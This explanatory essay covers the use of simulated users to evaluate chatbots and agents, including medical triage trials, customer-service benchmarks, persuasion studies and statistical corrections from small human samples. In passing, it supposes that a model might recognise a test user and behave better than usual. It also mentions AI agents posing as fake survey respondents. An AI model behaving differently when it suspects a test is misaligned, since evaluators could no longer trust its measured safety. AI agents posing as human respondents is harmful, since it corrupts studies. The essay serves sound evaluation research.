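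*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) describes an automated audit of how chatbots affect people. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the user in every conversation. It is given a persona, a scenario and a hidden adversarial goal, and the tested model receives only the messages Claude writes as the user. Each tested model has one conversation of at most six turns per scenario. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports a similar test of three health chatbots that people already use on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. The test covered more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation in several languages. The paper recommends such tests as standard practice for medical triage chatbots.

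Simulated people also serve as targets of persuasion, as in Anthropic's manipulation test of Mythos 5.1. They also play customers in tests of AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as changing a booking. In τ-bench, a widely used agent test, a language model gets instructions for playing a customer and chats with an agent that works for a shop or an airline. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state.

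Researchers usually simulate users for speed, cost and repeatability. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), a thesis, explains that a large enough study with people would not fit into the time available. It also calls simulated people "valid and effective proxies" because models learn from vast amounts of human text. That is a weak argument, since a model can learn to write like a person without its stated opinions changing when a person's would. A better reason is that nobody gets hurt. Testers can have a simulated teenager describe suicidal thoughts to a chatbot a thousand times, which no ethics board should allow with a real one.

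### The Oxford medical trial

A trial led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford shows how far simulated users can mislead. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), 1,298 people in Britain each played the patient in one scenario. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three randomly chosen groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

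The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and had a language model play the patient. VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, an account of the 2025 preprint, quotes the instructions. The simulated patient had to assess its symptoms with the chatbot's help, put medical terms into everyday language and keep its messages short. It was told not to use medical knowledge or invent symptoms.

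| Who assessed the scenario | Named at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7% |
| Person with a chatbot | At most 34.5% |
| Person without a chatbot | 47.0% |

Testers with only the simulated patients would have got the direction of the effect wrong. The simulated patients did about 14 percentage points better than the human control group, while people with the same chatbots did at least 12 points worse. As a ratio to the control group's result, that is 1.29 for the simulation and at most 0.73 for people. (VentureBeat's statement that the control group was "76% more likely" to succeed probably confuses odds with probability, since 47.0% is only about 1.4 times 34.5%.)

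The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the models did so at most 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without them.

### Where the conversations failed

Participants sometimes left out relevant details. One participant with the gallstones scenario told the chatbot about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. The wording of a message also affected the advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who told GPT-4o about the same bleed on the brain. One said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to seek help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

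Users also often left relevant conditions out of their final answers after these had come up in conversation. Models given the full scenario identified a relevant condition 95% of the time. One came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, but no group named one in more than 34.5% of its final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 29 points before the chatbot had named the condition, and by at least 31 more afterwards. University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that replies often mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled to tell apart.

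A simulated patient probably has less trouble with this last step because the model behind it could have diagnosed the case, and telling the model not to use medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. The model has also been given a tidy summary of the illness. Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, points out that real patients don't list every relevant symptom in their first sentence, and that they add distracting details because they can't tell what matters. She also questions whether the humans are the ones failing. A good doctor would have asked the person with gallstones where it hurt, and a simulated patient who volunteers everything hides a chatbot's failure to ask.

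The trial has limits. The participants were not ill, so they didn't have the pain that makes it hard to write clearly, or the first-hand experience that might have helped them answer questions. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Prolific, which sells access to human participants, helped fund the work. In heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, the computer scientist Ute Schmid objects that the figures for models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because experts probably wrote the queries. Her criticism of the 94.9% figure is fair, but it doesn't explain why simulated patients did so much better than people given the same scenarios.

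Researchers can make simulated patients less helpful. In *VeriSim* (2026), simulated patients who communicated less clearly reduced the diagnostic accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B from 84.5% to 69.2% and that of the much smaller Mistral-7B from 58.0% to 33.5%. Human evaluators rated the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. But even realistic conversations can produce a different error rate than real patients would, and the size of these drops depends on how much confusion the researchers added.

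### Benchmarks did worse still

Exam questions predicted people's results even less well. The Oxford team compared the models' scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with the results of people using the same models. The exam score was higher in 26 of 30 comparisons, and in some cases the model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) had people answer 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. When the model answered on its own with a single letter, as in the usual benchmark format, its accuracy differed from the users' by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points.

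The difference between the two models also shrank, from 25 points when they worked alone to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. Users left out information that GPT-4o needed, but they caught some of Llama's mistakes. A benchmark can therefore exaggerate how much users gain from a better model. Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on some of the human conversations, which raised the correlation between simulated and human accuracy on new questions by more than 0.2. Simulated users can therefore improve, but only after someone collects data from people.

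### Customers who are too easy to serve

Two studies replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, which used GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

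The simulated customers were easier to deal with. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulators tended to supply a name, an email address and an order number at once, where a person might write only that they needed help with a return. People sometimes complained that the agent was being ridiculous, while simulators more often changed the subject politely.

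More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini with a description of how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. These scores may overstate the simulators' realism, because the people were also playing a part from written instructions.

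Simulated customers also can't report whether they got what they wanted. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations, it overestimated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale. The automatic database check couldn't replace people's reports either. People judged 71% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful.

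In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate with simulated customers was too low on some tasks and too high on others. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each retail task, then picked 18 tasks, three at each success rate from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With American participants the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

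Part of that pattern could be luck. An agent with a true success rate of 15% on a task still has a 44% chance of failing five times in a row, and it would then seem to improve with any new customer, human or simulated. A second set of simulated runs would have shown how much of the gap was due to luck.

The simulation also matched some people better than others. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34. The error is the average gap between simulated and human success rates across the six difficulty levels.

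| Participants | Success with people | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| Black Americans, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

With about 40 people per group, even a perfect simulation would show an error of roughly 5 points by chance, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The gap between the two American dialects is more credible. Across all ages, the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the agent itself performed significantly worse for the second group.

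Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The user was to blame for 62% of the failures with people but 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would put too much effort into fixing the agent's mistakes and too little into helping customers who misunderstand or leave something out.

### Persuading a model and persuading a person

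Persuasion tests depend even more on the simulated person, because they measure a change in that person rather than in a database. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online arguments in which the original poster had confirmed whether a reply changed their view, and had models judge the same replies. Agreement between the models and the posters, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If half the replies had worked and the model predicted success half the time, a kappa of 0.178 would mean being right 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

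The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A developer who used them as targets might therefore underestimate how well a chatbot can influence people through their emotions, which is one of the main worries about manipulation.

Other comparisons also found a weak match. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, models predicted how far 1,035 people's beliefs had moved after advice from a chatbot, which in some cases had a hidden incentive. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the real changes, so they accounted for about 9% to 25% of the variation. Some models predicted too much change and others too little, so the direction of the error depended on which model was used. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that models had difficulty even when each participant's simulated counterpart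 had a matching persona and exactly the same information. This is a stricter test than checking whether group averages agree.

Simulated targets can be too easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares ordinary language-model targets with one that tracks its beliefs as a network of linked probabilities. Trivial arguments persuaded the ordinary targets but not the belief-tracking target. The persuaders also ranked differently depending on the target, and Gemini 3.1 Pro looked much less persuasive against the belief-tracking one.

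An artificial target can also be too hard to persuade. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), people and OpenAI's o3 tried to win support for one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. The first target was a bot that responded only to facts relevant to its assigned values. When o3 had to find out what information and values the bot had been given, it did no better than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well. When people replaced the bot, o3 did better than the human persuaders, although the difference was significant only when the persuaders could see the target's views. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 persuaded people through rhetoric, which had no effect on the bot.

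A safety test with that bot would have made o3 look like a poor persuader. The result shows that a target can be too rational to reveal a danger to people. But the bot was a simple program, and language-model targets might not have the same flaw.

### When one model family plays both parts

Using models from the same family as both system and user makes the test partly circular. They have learned from much the same data, so they are likely to share phrases, assumptions and mistakes. If the simulated user writes something ambiguous, the system may interpret it correctly where it would have misread a person. If both models wrongly treat two medicines as safe together, the simulated user will not question advice to combine them. A third model from the family, grading the conversation, may miss the error too.

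There is little direct evidence on how large this effect is. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.8% with GPT-4o as the customer, 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Results varied least between runs when the agent and customer were the same model, which they take as a hint that matching makes results more stable. Three runs per customer are too few to establish that, and the highest score came with another company's model. The range of about 9 points is better evidence for the broader claim that the choice of simulated user affects the results.

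Testers could measure the effect by pairing every system with every simulated user. For two families, A and B:

same-family advantage = ½ × [(AA + BB) − (AB + BA)]

In each pair of letters below, the first is the system and the second is the simulated user. If AA is 80%, BB is 76%, AB is 74% and BA is 70%, using the same model in both roles adds an average of 6 percentage points. ImpactBench can't make this check because Claude Sonnet 5 is its only simulated user. Keeping the user fixed makes the conversations more comparable, but it also means that Claude models are the only ones in the audit tested with a user from their own model family.

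An advantage of zero would not show that either simulated user resembles a person, because both could have the same faults. Zhou and colleagues tested simulators from many companies and found broadly the same faults in them.

### What goes missing

When a simulated user reports a change of mind, testers can't check the report against later behavior. The simulated user doesn't sign a petition on another website or give up part of a bonus, and nobody can ask it six months later whether it still agrees. Testers can ask whether it *would* donate, but that gives them another statement rather than an action.

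Confusion is easier to imitate, but testers can only prompt for the kinds they have thought of, and they have to guess how common each kind is. They would also have to imitate the Oxford participants who read the correct diagnosis and then settled on something else.

Simulations lose most of the evidence of how users learn over weeks, because each conversation normally starts afresh. Vaccaro and colleagues stress that some harms emerge only through sustained interaction, and a six-turn conversation is too short to show changes like those in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. Testers could give a simulated user a memory of 20 earlier chats, but they would still be relying on the model's prediction of how those chats would affect a person.

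Simulated users provide no evidence about physical skill, which still mattered in Active Site's laboratory trial. A simulated novice can only describe the experiment, so someone else has to judge whether it would have worked.

Unusual and vulnerable people are the hardest case because researchers have the most reason to simulate them when human studies would be least acceptable, and those cases also have the least human data for checking the simulation. Hullman and colleagues note that some researchers hope to use simulation for groups they can't easily reach and for experiments with new levels of ethical risk. There is little reason to trust a simulation of someone in a psychotic episode if simulations fit speakers of one American dialect worse than speakers of another in a conversation about returning a parcel.

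Finally, people do things that nobody thought to put in a prompt. Many novices in Active Site's trial never showed the model a photograph of their work. A simulated participant instructed to use every available tool would have uploaded one, and the researchers would not have learned that many novices don't.

### Questions that simulation can answer

Simulation works much better for testing what the system will say. For example, a test might check whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions after the tenth request, abandons a correct answer when a user insists that it is wrong, or encourages someone who has stopped taking their medication. The simulated user only has to send messages that a person might plausibly send, without believing or feeling anything.

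A single harmful reply to a simulated user shows that the model can produce one. Testers can also repeat the same kind of pressure on the next version of the model to see whether it resists better. Repeating it with people would be slow and sometimes cruel.

Finding no harmful replies is weaker evidence than finding some. If 300 conversations with a simulated user produce none, the true failure rate with that simulated user is probably below 1%. But the rate could be quite different for people who write in ways the simulated user never does. A model might also recognise an unusually polite and thorough user as a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

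Testers also can't read the rate of harm in everyday use directly from a simulation. It depends on who the users are:

failure rate in use = sum over types of user of (share of conversations × failure rate with that type)

Suppose a chatbot fails in 20% of conversations with users who put it under sustained pressure and in 1% of the others. If half the simulated users apply pressure, the measured failure rate will be 10.5%, but if only 2% of real users do, the rate in practice will be about 1.4%. A good simulation can estimate the failure rate for each kind of user, but the proportion of users of each kind has to come from records of real use. An audit in which every simulated user has an adversarial goal can therefore show which model best handles that kind of pressure, but not how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

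## Can a small human study correct a large simulated one?

If researchers test some real people and simulate the same people, they can measure how wrong the simulation is and correct it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to do this with any machine prediction. For a simple average, its formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians have long known. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies the approach to studies that combine people with language models.

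### The correction, step by step

Suppose researchers want to know how much the public trusts a chatbot, on a scale from 0 to 100.

1. They draw 200 people at random from the public and ask them.
2. They give a language model each person's profile and have it answer as that person.
3. They have the model answer for 10,000 more people, whose profiles come from the same population but whom nobody asks.
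4. They add the average human-minus-simulated difference among the 200 to the simulated average for the 10,000.

As a formula:

corrected average = average of the 10,000 simulated answers + average of (human answer − simulated answer) for the 200 people

Suppose the 10,000 simulated answers average 62. The 200 people's answers average 50, and the simulated answers for those same people average 61. The correction is 50 − 61 = −11, so the corrected average is 62 − 11 = 51.

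The result is 51 rather than 50 because the simulations of the 200 people scored a point lower than the simulations of everyone else. This suggests that the sample happened to be slightly less trusting than the public as a whole, and the formula uses the simulations only to adjust for that difference.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would be right on average over many repetitions of the study. If researchers draw the 200 people at random, their simulations will on average score the same as the simulations of the whole population, so the two simulated averages cancel out and leave the average human answer. This holds however inaccurate the simulation is. If every simulated answer were 30 points higher, the first part of the formula would rise by 30 and the correction would fall by 30. But the model must not have learned from the 200 people's answers, or its errors for them would be unusually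 small.

### How many people is the simulation worth?

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and a poor simulation adds noise. If simulated answers vary as much as human ones, the basic formula is less precise than ignoring the simulation whenever the correlation between them is below 0.5. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by adding a weight, w:

corrected average = human average + w × (simulated average of the large group − simulated average of the people tested)

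A weight of 1 gives the basic formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the simulation. With very many simulated participants, the best weight is r × (standard deviation of human answers ÷ standard deviation of simulated answers), where r is the correlation between people's answers and their simulations' answers. In the example, if r is 0.5 and the standard deviations are equal, the best weight is 0.5 and the estimate is 50.5.

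A simulation with correlation r predicts a share r² of the variation in people's answers. The huge simulated sample takes care of that share, so the human sample only has to deal with the remaining 1 − r². This gives the effective sample size, the number of people who would provide the same precision without any simulation:

effective sample size ≈ n ÷ (1 − r²)

With r = 0.5, 200 people are worth about 267. With r = 0.9, they are worth at most about 1,050, however many simulated participants there are. With r = 0.9 but only 1,000 simulated participants, they would be worth about 615.

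The correlations in actual studies are closer to 0.5 than to 0.9, and often below both.

| Simulation | r | What 200 people would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins answering new questions (Peng and colleagues) | 0.20 | 208 |
| Models predicting belief change after a chatbot's advice (*The Hidden Puppet Master*) | 0.3 to 0.5 | 220 to 267 |
| GPT-5-mini predicting how people rate their own health | 0.44 | 248 |
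| Hypothetical excellent simulation | 0.90 | 1,050 |

The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues reported for GPT-4 doesn't belong in this table because it was calculated from the average effects of different treatments. The formula requires a correlation between individual people and their simulations. Using 0.85 would wrongly give a sample of 200 people an effective size of about 720.

Simulations may never reach a correlation of 0.9 for many attitudes, however good the models become. Hullman and colleagues point out that people often answer the same question differently at different times, and no simulation can fully predict this variation.

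### Measured gains

The health figure comes from *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026), which tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys. The extra profiles came from a census-style file of more than three million people. The best language models increased the effective sample size by less than 3% on average in each survey. Self-rated health was one of the most predictable questions.

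Conventional statistical models did better, with average gains of about 7% to 12%, but they need human answers to learn from. On self-rated health, such a model needed roughly 1,000 answers to match GPT-5-mini. Language models are therefore most useful for new questions, which include most questions about how people react to a new AI system.

Other gains have been modest too. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the resulting estimate was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone. That corresponds to an r of about 0.35.

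Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, used 100 human answers to each of three questions on diet, economics and politics. Without correction, their four ways of simulating answers missed the true average by 35% to 86%. Weighted correction reduced the error to between 3% and 5%, but nearly all of that accuracy came from the human answers. Adding simulated answers increased the effective sample size by an average of only 1% to 7%, so about 107 people with no simulation would have done as well as the best method. Without the weight, the correction made the estimates less precise, as if the researchers had discarded 32% to 43% of their human data.

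Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of human answers between training the model and correcting it. Using most of them for correction worked better than the common practice of using all of them for training.

Even a small gain can be worth having if simulated answers are cheap enough. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives a planning example with a $5,000 budget, where a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The example's invented data has correlations of about 0.64 and 0.77 in the two groups, higher than most real ones, but the best plan still spends 97% of the money on people.

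### When the human sample is too small

*PPI++* promises intervals that "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", which here means the human answers. That guarantee holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that it fails in small ones because researchers have to estimate the best weight from the same few people. If answers follow a normal distribution, the weighted version helps only when:

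r > 1 ÷ √(n − 2)

For 200 people, the threshold is a correlation of 0.07, which most simulations should exceed. For 20 people it is 0.24, which is higher than the correlation for digital twins on new questions. Anthropic's chemistry trial had seven people with the model and three without it. If researchers corrected each group separately, the thresholds would be 0.45 and 1, so no simulation could help with the control group. Mani and colleagues also found that estimating the weight and the average from the same people tends to make confidence intervals too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the threshold.

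Only a fairly narrow range of studies therefore benefits. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data for a stable correction would be just as happy with the human data alone. At r = 0.2, I think most would be, since the simulation adds the equivalent of eight people to a sample of 200.

### Why treatment effects can gain less than averages

Most safety studies measure a difference between groups, such as how much more people believe a claim after talking to a chatbot. Researchers can correct each group's average and subtract one from the other. The relevant r is then the correlation among people within the same group, which can be much lower than the correlation across everyone.

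Suppose people average 70 with a chatbot and 50 without it, with a standard deviation of 10 in each group. A simulation gets both averages and both standard deviations exactly right, but within each group its predictions are uncorrelated with people's actual scores. Across all 200 participants, r is still 0.5, because the simulation correctly predicts higher scores for the chatbot group. The formula would suggest an effective sample size of 267. But because r is zero within each group, the effective sample size for estimating the chatbot's effect is still 200.

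A simulation that triples the effect can still be useful if it correctly predicts who will score higher within each group, because correcting it with the human data removes the exaggeration. So the best simulation for this purpose may not be the one with the most realistic averages.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce average human effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Information about those individual differences seems more useful here. Newer models and richer profiles did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

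Simulation may also add little to persuasion studies, because they already ask for people's opinions before the conversation. If that first rating has a correlation of 0.8 with the final one, it accounts for 64% of the variation in the final rating without any simulation. A simulated participant who knows the first rating may do little more than repeat it. If the simulation explains only 4% of the remaining variation, it increases the effective sample size by about 4%.

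### What the correction cannot repair

The correction treats the human answers as the truth, so it carries over any fault in them. In the earlier example, wrong advice misleads 30% of weekly chatbot users but 45% of the public. If a simulation predicts 20% for everyone and the human sample consists only of weekly users, the correction raises the estimate to 30%, which is still 15 points too low. Adding simulated participants would only make researchers more confident in the wrong number. Weighting can help if researchers know how the sample differs from the public and have tested enough people of each kind.

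Fake respondents cause a similar error. If AI agents like Westwood's exaggerate an effect in the "human" sample, the corrected estimate will exaggerate it too. The agents might also make the simulation look more accurate than it is. If they run on a model similar to the simulation's, their answers could match the simulated ones closely, which would raise r and narrow the confidence interval around the wrong result.

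Researchers also can't correct a simulation's estimate of an outcome that they never measure in people. They can correct a simulation of whether people give away a £1 bonus, but they can't use that correction to work out the simulation's error for life savings, a year of emotional dependence, or how someone in crisis responds to a chatbot.

A correction applies to only one question, population and setting. The method in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) therefore requires separate human answers for every question. A team that simulates 20 versions of a warning can't test people on one version and apply the correction to the other 19, because the simulation's error may differ between versions.

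If researchers replace the model that simulates the participants, they can simulate the same 200 people again and calculate a new correction from the old human answers, provided that the new model wasn't trained on those answers. But they need new human answers when a company replaces the chatbot that people talked to, because the old ones are out of date.

### Uses in AI evaluation

No published study appears to use this method to measure how much an AI persuades people, wins their trust or improves their performance. Van Loon and Kanopka illustrate their software with an experiment on a persuasive message, but the data is invented.

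The example is still useful because the true effect is known to be 0.3. The 200 invented people alone give an estimate of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.76). Adding 1,000 simulated participants changes the estimate to 0.18 (−0.01 to 0.37). Both intervals contain the true effect and the second is narrower, but a researcher would call only the first result significant.

The closest real application is an audit of what chatbots say. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) examined whether models answered questions about the 2024 US presidential election differently when told different things about the user. People rated how much pairs of answers differed in substance, and GPT-5-mini predicted their ratings. The researchers used human ratings from related comparisons to adjust GPT-5-mini's predictions,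 then corrected each comparison with its own human ratings. This substantially narrowed the confidence intervals when human ratings were scarce. But the raters were judging text, and such judgments are usually easier to predict than changes in someone's own beliefs. The audit also didn't test whether the answers influenced anyone.

Persuasion is probably the best place to try the method next, because the studies are large, the outcomes are quick to measure and a model can simulate the whole conversation. If a correlation of 0.3 to 0.5 held within each group, after accounting for people's first ratings, a study of 2,000 people would be about as precise as a study of 2,200 to 2,670 people without the method.

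Laboratory uplift trials have much less to gain from simulation. A model can't carry out a simulated novice's experiment, though it could try to predict from each person's background whether they would succeed. If those predictions had a correlation of 0.3 with the results, Active Site's 153 participants would give about as much precision as 168 would without the predictions. Detecting a doubling of the success rate would have taken about 500 participants.
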